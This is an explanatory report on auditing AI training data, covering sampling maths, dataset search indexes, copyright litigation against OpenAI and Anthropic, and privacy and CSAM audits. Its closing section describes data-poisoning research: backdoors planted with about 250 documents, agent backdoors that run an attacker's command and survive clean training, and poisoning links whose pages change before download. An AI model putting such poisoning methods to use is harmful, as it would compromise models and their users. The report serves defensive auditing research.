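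The Latvian company Tilde tried to remove Russian propaganda by domain from the training data for TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages trained on 2 trillion tokens. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the developers first checked the 300 most common domains in each language for low-quality sources. They then used blocklists to remove the Pravda network, outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted.

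The team read the remaining Russian text and still found strong anti-Western sentiment and propaganda against Ukraine. Bergmanis and colleagues blame Russian law, which makes opposition to the war a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Most Russian-language text comes from Russia, so even an ordinary forum there is likely to lean towards the official view on the war.

The team therefore switched from filtering by site to filtering by subject. Software sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they used, and the team deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The method is crude because it deletes criticism of the war along with support for it, and the team acknowledges that it may have removed some genuine public discussion. The team has not tested the model for political bias,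 so nobody knows how much either filter changed its answers.

An auditor with a list of TildeOpen's domains could confirm that the blocked sites were absent. The auditor would see almost no sign of the second filter, because it removed documents by subject and could leave other pages from the same site in place.

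## What would a sample of documents reveal?

A sample lets an auditor read the text itself and check things that a list of websites can't show, such as whether an ordinary-looking page repeats official wording. How much it reveals depends mostly on how common the material the auditor is looking for is. A few hundred documents are enough to find something that makes up 2% of the data, but finding a handful of poisoned pages may take more than a hundred million. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to hand over documents, and Shen and colleagues note that a full check of data quality often needs more access than existing policy provides. Evidence on what samples reveal therefore comes mainly from public datasets, which researchers can sample themselves.

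### The odds of finding one document

Suppose that a share *p* of the documents in a dataset is of the kind the auditor is looking for. One document drawn at random is of some other kind with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* random documents are all of some other kind is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a share *p* of the documents are of the kind the auditor is looking for, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires a random sample of *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) documents. When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*p*. The table applies the formula to two shares that researchers have measured and to a hypothetical attack with 250 poisoned documents, which can be enough to plant a backdoor.

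| What the auditor is looking for | Share of documents | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| State-coordinated text in the Chinese part of CulturaX | 1.64% | 182 |
| State media in the English pages of FineWeb in 2025 | 0.19% | 1,576 |
| 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion | 0.0000025% | About 120 million |

At a minute per document, a reader would need about three hours for the first sample, 26 hours for the second and 228 years without a break for the third. The sample size needed depends on the share of documents that contain the material. If 1.64% of the documents contain state text, a sample of 182 is enough whether the dataset has ten million documents or ten billion. An attacker's 250 documents become a smaller share as the dataset grows, so the sample has to grow with it.

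Finding one state-coordinated document proves that such material is present but gives little information about how common it is. A sample of 182 documents would contain three such documents on average, but a count of three is consistent with any share from about 0.3% to 5%.

By the same formula, if 10,000 random documents are all clean, the true share is probably below 0.03%, because a higher share would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, 0.03% is still 3 million documents, 12,000 times as many as the imagined attacker used.

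### Seeing a document is not recognising it

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every relevant document on sight. Waight and colleagues could identify scripted articles only because they had a collection of them for comparison. A reader without that collection would mistake a scripted article for an ordinary news story.

If an auditor recognises only a fraction *r* of the relevant documents, the detectable share falls from *p* to *r* × *p*. An auditor who misses half of the state-coordinated text would need 364 Chinese documents instead of 182. One who recognises only the 12% that came from known government or news sites would need 1,521.

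False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. Suppose an auditor's software catches half of the state text and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In 10,000 Chinese documents it would flag about 180, of which only 82 would be state text. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (1.8% − 1%) / (50% − 1%), or about 1.6%, which is close to the true value. To measure the error rates, someone has to check a set of documents by hand.

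That check may require a specialist. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), an AI model looked for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, which has 26.5 million documents. The model reported a group of 73,835 pages as machine-translated junk. A native speaker then read 14 of them without knowing why the researchers had chosen them, and found a defect in only one, which was no worse than in a random set of Slovak pages. The same speaker confirmed the model's other six findings.

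### Sampling within languages, topics and sources

An auditor can improve the odds of finding the material with *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the dataset into groups and sampling each one separately. This helps when the material is concentrated in some of the groups. The table uses the state media shares from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, which include independent public broadcasters as well as state-controlled outlets.

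| Language | State media share of pages | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 16 |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 37 |
| Russian | 1.0% | About 300 |
| Chinese | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

A single random sample from the whole dataset would probably miss the Uyghur pages. If one document in 100,000 were in Uyghur, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about 90% of the time. A sample could miss documents on a rare topic for the same reason. Among the Chinese documents in CulturaX that mention particular leaders, institutions or other politically sensitive subjects, the share that matched state text ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the subject. An auditor who sampled only documents on one of these subjects would need between 11 and 90 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one match.

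Auditors also need a separate sample from each training stage. One of the post-training datasets for Olmo 3 has about 255,000 documents, compared with 9.7 billion in the cleaned web pool. If the Allen Institute mixed the two and drew 10,000 documents at random, the sample would probably contain nothing from the post-training set, although that data has a large effect on the model's behaviour.

Šuppa and colleagues tested whether targeted samples do better. They gave the same AI model four sets of 300 Slovak documents, each chosen by a different rule, and asked it to propose patterns for identifying bad data. They counted a pattern as confirmed if the native speaker's labels supported it.

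| How the researchers chose the 300 documents | Share of the corpus that qualifies | Confirmed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 2 |
| Language software was least sure the text was Slovak | 0.49% | 4 |
| Other language software disagreed that the text was Slovak | 3.12% | 2 |
| The document had at least 100 near-copies | 0.23% | 2 |

The random sample was enough to reveal the biggest problem, a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.32% of the corpus. A random sample of 300 pages would contain about 16 of them. Pornographic spam made up only 0.2% to 0.39% of the corpus, depending on the pattern, so the same size sample would contain about one such page or none. The model did not identify the spam from the random sample.

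Targeted sampling helps most when the rule for selecting documents fits the problem. Czech pages mislabelled as Slovak made up 0.12% of the corpus, and all of them were among the documents on which the language tools disagreed. A sample of 300 from that group would contain about 12 of them, compared with fewer than one on average in a random sample of the same size. To estimate their share of the whole corpus, the auditor multiplies their share of the group by the group's share of the corpus, so the developer has to disclose the group sizes too.

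An auditor who received only older pages would also have missed the machine-generated network, which was almost absent before 2022 but supplied 38.7% of the pages from a crawl in early 2023. Its pages were longer than average and contained 12.3% of all the words, so an auditor who counted documents would underestimate how much of the training text came from it.

### If the developer draws the sample

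The formula holds only if every document has the same chance of selection. Suppose that 2% of a developer's documents come from a pirate library and the developer leaves them out before drawing the sample. The auditor reads 10,000 documents, finds no pirated books and correctly applies the formula to conclude that they make up less than 0.03% of the data. The true share is more than 60 times that limit.

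A developer can also mislead an auditor without meaning to. It may leave out licensed articles because the contract forbids sharing them, or private messages to protect users. It may sample from the cleaned pool instead of the final training mix, and for Olmo 3 the two were very different. An auditor therefore needs to know which collection the developer sampled and what it excluded. If the auditor chose the documents by random number, the developer couldn't pick favourable ones, but the auditor would still have to trust that the numbered list is complete.

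The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a standard that took effect in November 2025, relies on samples, mostly the developer's own. It calls for providers to sample each source and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Its reference method for assessing the filtered data also calls for people to review at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and for software to check at least 10% of the data. At least 96% of the items people review and 98% of those software checks must pass.

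These tests can catch a badly contaminated source but not a small attack. If 250 of 10 billion documents were poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 would have a one in 10,000 chance of including any of them. The software check would cover about 25 of the poisoned documents, but even if it recognised all 25, the pass rate would not noticeably change. The standard separately requires providers to inspect their models for backdoors.

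The standard would not detect Chinese state influence either, since it counts text that harms the "national image" as a failure. Data could pass because the provider had removed criticism of the government.

### Identity documents in CommonPool

The most detailed audit by sample is *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), which looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, taken from web pages that Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022. The researchers used the official small version, a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million images.

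The 12.8 million images were too many to inspect by hand, so the team used software to narrow them down. One program read the text in the images, another flagged possible names and identity numbers, and keyword searches looked for terms such as "driver's license". The researchers then inspected the flagged images, because many were false alarms. They found credit cards, passports, driver's licences, US social security numbers and birth certificates. They reported these as examples and did not estimate how many the full dataset contains.

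They did make an estimate for résumés. A keyword search produced 3,770 matches, of which 3,634 were still available to download. Removing templates, fakes and unreadable images left 805. The team then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 résumés that matched a public profile or news article on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

The sample was one-thousandth of the dataset, so 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in total. Allowing for chance, Hong and colleagues put the number between 136,000 and 200,000. They treat this estimate as a minimum, because the keywords missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

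A second estimate covered faces that the creators' privacy protection had missed. The creators had run software to find faces so that the download tool could blur them. The researchers ran a different face detector on 100,000 random images, and it found faces in 1,445 images where the original had found none. A manual check confirmed that 854 of these showed real people, which works out at between 100 million and 119 million images in the full dataset. Most of the missed faces were small.

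The range for faces extends about 9% either side of its midpoint, and the range for résumés about 19%, even though the face sample was much smaller. Precision depends mainly on how many examples the auditor finds. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so finding four times as many examples roughly halves it.

The audit also shows how a sample can differ from the data a developer used. CommonPool is a list of links, and by April 2025 more than a fifth of the links in the sample no longer worked. Companies that downloaded the images earlier would have received some that the auditors never saw. Links whose captions mentioned credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than average, so the missing images were not quite a random selection.

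A domain list would have revealed very little of this. The most common sources of the 168 résumés were image servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, and the servers' names don't indicate what the pictures show.

### Political content in language model data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used samples to measure political slant in the training data of three open model families. They had the complete datasets but sampled them because their software took about a day to classify 100,000 documents on one graphics processor. At that speed, classifying 10 billion documents would take more than 270 years.

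They drew the documents by *reservoir sampling*, which gives each document an equal chance of selection even if nobody knows the total in advance. The program keeps the first *N* documents it reads. After that, it keeps the *i*th document with probability *N*/*i*, and each time it keeps a new one, it discards a random document from those it already holds. *N* was 500,000 for the largest dataset and 200,000 for most of the others. The team left out code and mathematics, then removed non-English documents.

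Two AI models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, using terms and party positions from US politics. Neutral documents include those with no political content.

| Dataset | Documents analysed | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, main pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, end of pretraining) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
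| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers (post-training) | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs (post-training) | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. Post-training data contained less political material than pretraining data, but the imbalance was larger. An auditor with only a pretraining sample would not see this difference.

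The samples are large enough that chance adds very little error. For Dolma 3, the 95% range for the ratio is 1.73 to 1.82. But this range does not include the classifier's mistakes, which matter more. In tests on news articles that people had labelled, the classifier caught 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On general web documents, it caught 81% and 89%. Correcting only for these misses would raise the Dolma 3 ratio to between about 1.9 and 2.3. A bigger sample would not fix this, because the classifier would still miss the same kinds of text.

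The team also asked each model about 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one in favour of free childcare, 2,160 times each in varied wording. For eight policy issues, the team then compared each model's average position with the balance of supporting and opposing documents in its training data. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because each correlation rests on only eight points. The pretraining datasets' positions on the same issues also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match another developer's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish that the data caused the opinions. The slant could also come from who writes on the English-language web rather than from any institution.

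### What a sample can do for each harm

Samples work best for detecting institutional influence, because the material is fairly common and the auditor wants to know its share. A random sample of 10,000 Chinese documents would put the share of state-coordinated text between about 1.4% and 1.9%, if the auditor could recognise such text as well as Waight and colleagues did. Separate samples by language and topic would show where this text is concentrated. The auditor would still need to test the model to find out whether the text affected its answers.

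**Unlicensed use of a given work.** A novel that appears once among 10 billion documents has a one in a million chance of being in a sample of 10,000. Articles from a large newspaper are more likely to appear. If a developer used 500,000 of them, they would make up 0.005% of the documents, and a sample of about 60,000 would probably include at least one. But the article would not show whether the developer had a licence for it.

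A sample can help authors even if it doesn't include their books, because it can reveal where the training data came from. If it contains several novels known to be in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, the developer may well have used the whole collection. But if the training data has 10 billion documents, an auditor would need a random sample of about 150,000 to be likely to find even one book from Books3. An auditor who sampled only the longest documents would need far fewer.

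**Poisoning.** If 250 documents in a corpus of 10 billion are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a one in 4,000 chance of including any of them. Knowing where to look improves the odds. If all 250 were in a collection of 10 million programming tutorials, a sample of about 120,000 tutorials would have a 95% chance of including one. If they were in a post-training set of 255,000 documents, about 3,000 would be enough. The auditor might still read a poisoned tutorial and see only a slightly odd piece of code.

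## What can be found with access to the whole dataset?

With the whole dataset, an auditor can search for a particular text instead of hoping that it turns up in a sample. For example, an auditor can find a single copy of a novel among billions of documents by searching for a few of its sentences. Such searches give the best evidence that a developer used a work. They often can't show whether the use was lawful, because the text in the dataset can be the same whether the developer bought and scanned the book or downloaded it from a pirate site.

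### How to search trillions of words

Reading several trillion tokens for every query would take too long, so researchers build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a *suffix array*, a sorted list of every position in the text. For example, the four-word corpus "the old man slept" gives four strings, one running from each word to the end: "the old man slept", "old man slept", "man slept" and "slept". The program sorts them alphabetically and stores only their starting positions, in this case 3, 2, 4, 1.

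To look up "old man", the program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later alphabetically, and discards the half that can't contain it. Each step halves what is left, so searching a list of 5 trillion positions takes about 43 steps. All occurrences of a phrase are adjacent in the list, so the program counts them by finding the first and the last.

The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position. The team indexed four public datasets totaling about 5 trillion tokens, which works out to 35 terabytes. The index stays on disk, so searching it takes very little computing power.

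*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text. Its developers indexed two training datasets and three Common Crawl snapshots from January to March 2025, and put a public search page online. They also searched the data for questions from standard AI tests. Most of the questions they found appeared with the correct answer, so a model trained on those pages could do well on the tests by remembering the answers.

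An exact search for a phrase fails if a single character is different. Suppose a scanned book has one wrong character in every hundred. A 50-word phrase has about 300 characters, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. For a ten-word phrase, the chance is about 55%. An auditor should therefore search for many short phrases instead of one long one. The chance that ten different ten-word phrases all contain an error is about one in 2,700.

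Auditors can also learn a lot by counting. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents a toolkit for counting and searching, which its developers ran on datasets of up to 2.7 trillion tokens. The paper shows that the longest document in The Pile and the longest in RedPajama both have exactly 28,121,329 tokens. They are almost certainly the same file, which suggests that the two datasets share a source. An auditor who has the final training mix can also count how often the model's developer repeated each document. This could show that a state newspaper had more weight in training than its share of the cleaned data suggests.

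Counting works without any prior suspicion, but it finds only what is common or extreme. It would miss a novel that appears once. An auditor can find the novel by searching for its text, but an auditor looking for hidden poisoned data usually doesn't have any text to search for.

### Copies that are not identical

Text often changes before it enters a dataset because websites shorten articles, editors correct them and software strips out headings. Auditors find the altered copies by measuring how many short runs of words two texts share, which is how Waight and colleagues found state media in CulturaX.

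The New York Times and the Daily News group, which are suing OpenAI, use a stricter rule, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. They ask for judgment only on articles where OpenAI's copy contains at least 80% of the article's three-word sequences and shares a run of 16 words with it. They remove quotations first, because two newspapers can quote the same speech without copying each other. Another publisher, Ziff Davis, sets its thresholds at 80% and 95%, depending on the test.

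A high threshold prevents false alarms but misses altered copies. If someone changed every sixteenth word of an article, the copy would still share 81% of its three-word sequences with the original, but no unchanged run would be longer than 15 words, so the article would fall below the threshold. The newspapers leave such articles for a jury to consider.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that searches trillions of tokens for a phrase and also finds versions with words added, removed or replaced, including by words of similar meaning. It should catch light rewording, but it would probably miss a translation or summary, which shares almost no wording with the original.

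### From a model's answer back to the data

An auditor can also start with something a model wrote and look for its source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for models whose complete training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and retrieves the documents that contain them. It uses an infini-gram index and looks up many stretches at once.

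A match between a model's answer and the dataset shows that the wording is in the data, but the model may have learned it from another page or composed a common sentence by itself. An auditor learns even less from finding no match. If a model describes a government favourably in its own words, an auditor who searches the dataset for that wording may find nothing, even if thousands of state media articles shaped the answer.

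Small changes can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method, on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source first. Each changed name splits the snippet into shorter pieces that also appear in many unrelated programs.

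### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Auditors can compare the *hashes*, or digital fingerprints, of image files with lists of hashes from known images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it identifies only exact copies. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so a resized copy gets a similar hash. Neither can identify an image if no version of it is on a list.

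The best-known audit of this kind examined LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion images on the web that developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that the index included images of child sexual abuse. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the method. The team used both kinds of hash to find known images. It then looked for new ones by searching for similar pictures and using AI classifiers, and outside organisations checked the candidates.

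Stanford researchers examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.6% of the LAION index. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that they confirmed 1,008 images of child sexual abuse and called that number a significant undercount. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) puts the number of suspected images at more than 3,200. If those were all the illegal images in the index, an auditor would need a random sample of more than 5 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one.

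One reason for the undercount is probably that hash lists contain only images that investigators already know about. Another is probably that LAION-5B, like CommonPool, consists of links, and nobody can calculate a perceptual hash from a link that no longer works. 404 Media quotes the researchers' conclusion that anyone who had downloaded the dataset's images, even in late 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal ones.

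LAION, the non-profit that made the index, took it offline along with a smaller one. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links that matched lists from child protection organisations. The cleaned version is safer, but matching against lists can't remove images that are not on them. The audit was possible because LAION had published the index. Outside researchers could not have compared the same links with the hash lists if a company had collected them privately.

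### The inspection in the New York Times case

Few outsiders have searched a large company's private training data. The best-documented case is the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which other news publishers later joined. The Times asked for a list of every item in the training data. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models that it could find "after a reasonable search", but its offer did not mention post-training data.

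In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no tools to search the data efficiently. Infini-gram had been public for eight months, although building an index of a company's data would have taken time. The court ordered a supervised inspection in what the parties called a sandbox, a single room in San Francisco with laptops supplied by OpenAI.

The publishers describe what followed in *News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions Against OpenAI* (2026). Their lawyers and experts had to fly across the country. They counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and they say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down running searches. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

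OpenAI gives a different account of the erased files in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's set-up, which wiped the folders on a temporary drive where the Times should not have stored its results. It also says no data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again. Even on this account, the inspection was fragile, because OpenAI controlled the machines the auditors used.

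The larger dispute is about whether the inspection was necessary in this form. The publishers say OpenAI had already searched for their content and concealed this for two years. They say the facts came out only in April 2026, when they questioned an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, for a second time about topics including an internal project called Giraffe. The public version of their sanctions motion blacks out most of what Monaco said. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had found in *Opinion & Order Re* (2026) that he was not sufficiently prepared for the first session. OpenAI denies the accusation, and MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent. The court had not ruled on the motion when the parties filed their main arguments in September.

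The inspection still revealed far more than testing the models had. The publishers claim copyright in 10.8 million works, and their experts found 6.3 million of these (58%) in the training data, according to PPC Land, which cites OpenAI's brief. Experts for three of the publisher groups also tried to make GPT models recite articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that aren't public. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says this yielded parts of less than 2.6% of those groups' works.

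OpenAI argues that nothing shows it copied the other 4.5 million works. Some may be absent, but others may be in the data in a form that the matching rules miss, or in datasets that the search did not cover.

Even a perfect match may not show where an article came from. OpenAI says it used a filtered version of Common Crawl and built other datasets from a wide variety of websites. PPC Land reports that OpenAI also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. The licence allowed only non-commercial work on linguistic education, research and technology. An article from 1995 could have come from any of these sources. If it came from the research collection, the Times might argue that OpenAI broke the licence, but it would need records of what OpenAI did with the collection to show that.

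Both sides asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to decide the main questions without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department supported OpenAI and that any trial would take place in 2027. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that Stein had not ruled by 2 November 2026.

### Pirate libraries and renamed datasets

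Authors can search two large collections of pirated books without a developer's help. The Atlantic published a search tool for Books3 in 2023 and one for Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger pirate library, in 2025. The Books3 tool was especially useful because the collection was part of The Pile, a public dataset that several developers used. The LibGen tool is less conclusive because it shows what the library held, but not which files a particular company downloaded or trained on.

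The missing link can come from a company's own records. *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), from a group of authors in a related case against OpenAI, presents such evidence. It alleges that OpenAI employees downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018 and again later, and that the company internally called two of its datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" but named them "Books1" and "Books2" in its research paper on GPT-3. These are one side's claims, and the public version of the memorandum omits many details. If the claims are true, a reader of the GPT-3 paper would have known that OpenAI used two collections of books, but not that they came from a pirate site.

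Full access in 2024 would not necessarily have helped either, because OpenAI deleted both datasets in 2022. Legal Reader quotes Wang's observation that, according to OpenAI, it has never deleted any other training datasets. OpenAI first said it deleted them because it no longer used them, and later claimed that its reasons were confidential legal advice. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Wang ordered the company to hand over staff messages about the deletion. A further order covered its in-house lawyers' messages. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the judge's view that these were "likely probative of willfulness", meaning they could help show that OpenAI knowingly broke the law.

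### Bartz v. Anthropic

The outcome of *Bartz v. Anthropic* depended on where Anthropic got the books. Three authors sued the company in 2024 over books it had used to develop Claude. Anthropic had downloaded copies from LibGen and a similar site, the Pirate Library Mirror, and had also bought and scanned printed books.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on books they bought legally but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). He called the training itself highly transformative, which weighs in favour of *fair use*, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. But he held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's collection of pirated copies of books it could have bought.

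An auditor with only the training data could not easily have applied that distinction. A chapter contains nearly the same words whether it was scanned from a printed copy or taken from a pirated e-book. Scanning errors or leftover page numbers might give a clue, but cleaning removes many of them, and pirate libraries contain scans too. LibGen's catalogue identifies each file by its hash, so an auditor with the original downloads could match them exactly, but training data usually consists of text extracted from the files, which has a different hash.

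The authors who sued Anthropic could prove where the books came from because the lawsuit gave them access to the company's internal records. To trace where data came from, an auditor would learn more from download logs, purchase receipts and licence contracts than from trillions of tokens of text. EU officials can already request some of this information in a provider's technical documentation.

Courts have not settled how much provenance matters. Alsup's decision does not bind other courts, and the Times argues that training on its articles is not fair use however OpenAI obtained them. If Stein agrees, finding an article in the data could be enough for a publisher's case, because the publisher already knows whether it sold the company a licence. If other judges follow Alsup, copyright holders will also have to find out how the developer got its copy.

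Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before fees and costs, and by April copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of them. The owners gave up claims over the past copying and use of those works for AI, but can still sue over what Claude writes or anything Anthropic does after August 2025. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed, and *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* says that payments will begin only once the courts have resolved any appeals.

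### What an inclusion check would give rightsholders

The settlement's list of works is close to an inclusion check, because an author can look up a title and see whether Anthropic downloaded it from a pirate library. The list does not show whether the company trained Claude on the book, and it omits many works that Anthropic downloaded. To be on the list, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. The owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Authors who had not registered their books and two Italian publishers were among those who objected, but the court refused to add their works. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people the settlement left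 out.

Those conditions were set for a legal settlement, and a search of the training text would not need them. Common Crawl's public search page shows that a search service is possible. A developer could build one for its own data, and an index like infini-gram's would take about 70 terabytes for 10 trillion tokens. The Times had to wait months to start checking whether its text was in the data. With a search service, a copyright holder could submit a passage and get an answer without traveling to San Francisco, and no outsider would see the rest of the data.

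Some works would still slip through, depending on how the developer designed the check:

| Work | Why the check might miss it |
|---|---|
| A scanned book with many errors | An exact search fails if any character in the phrase is wrong |
| A translation | It has almost no wording in common with the original |
| A photograph that someone cropped or recoloured | Its cryptographic hash is different, and its perceptual hash may be too |
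| A self-published novel without an ISBN | A check by book number can't look it up |
| A book in a dataset that the developer deleted | There is no text left to search |
| An article that an AI model rewrote as synthetic data | The new version uses different words |

Short texts, by contrast, can match even when the full work is not in the data. A headline or a line from a poem may appear on thousands of pages, and even a distinctive sentence from a novel might come from a review that quotes it. A useful check would report how much of the whole work is in the data, as the newspapers' 80% rule does, and not just whether one phrase matches.

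The answer would be more useful if it included the web address or the name of the dataset, the date of collection and the basis on which the developer acquired the text. A novelist could then tell whether the developer used a bought copy or a pirated one. The developer would have to record these details when it collected the data and keep them after deleting the text. If OpenAI had kept such a list for Books1 and Books2, authors could still look up their books in it.

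## Can poisoning be found even with the whole dataset?

An auditor with the whole dataset can find crude poison, such as a few hundred pages that repeat the same nonsense, because software can search for such patterns. Poison that reads like ordinary text is much harder to find, and some training data can change a model's behaviour even though nothing in the text looks wrong. Filters have caught nearly all the poison in some experiments and almost none in others. These experiments used far less data than large models are trained on.

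### How 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion tokens, or about 100,000 books. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

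The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the bigger ones trained on more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the poisoning worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

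The team measured the attack's effect by *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was as easy to poison as the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly four books, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. The team suggests that bigger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text.

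The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage of the training data when the team taught a model to switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning, a form of post-training, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Planting that backdoor took about as many poisoned examples whether the clean data had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

These behaviours are simple, and the team chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

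Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command, would survive later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all the later training. Given 32 attempts at each request, the largest model ran the command at least once for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, and for 10.5% when it was a strange string of characters. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

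In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger string activated the backdoor on 1.4% of requests. So a backdoor can survive clean post-training, but this one needed far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

A fixed number does not seem to be enough for every kind of poisoning either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a favourable opinion of a person, country or religion. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the percentage mattered. The figure of 250 is best supported for simple behaviours set off by a fixed trigger.

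### Pages that change before the download

Poison can enter a dataset after its makers have checked it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets that, like LAION-5B, are lists of links. Developers download the linked images months or years after the people who compiled the list saw them. In the meantime, a site's owner can replace an image, or the domain can expire and a new owner can put something else at the old address.

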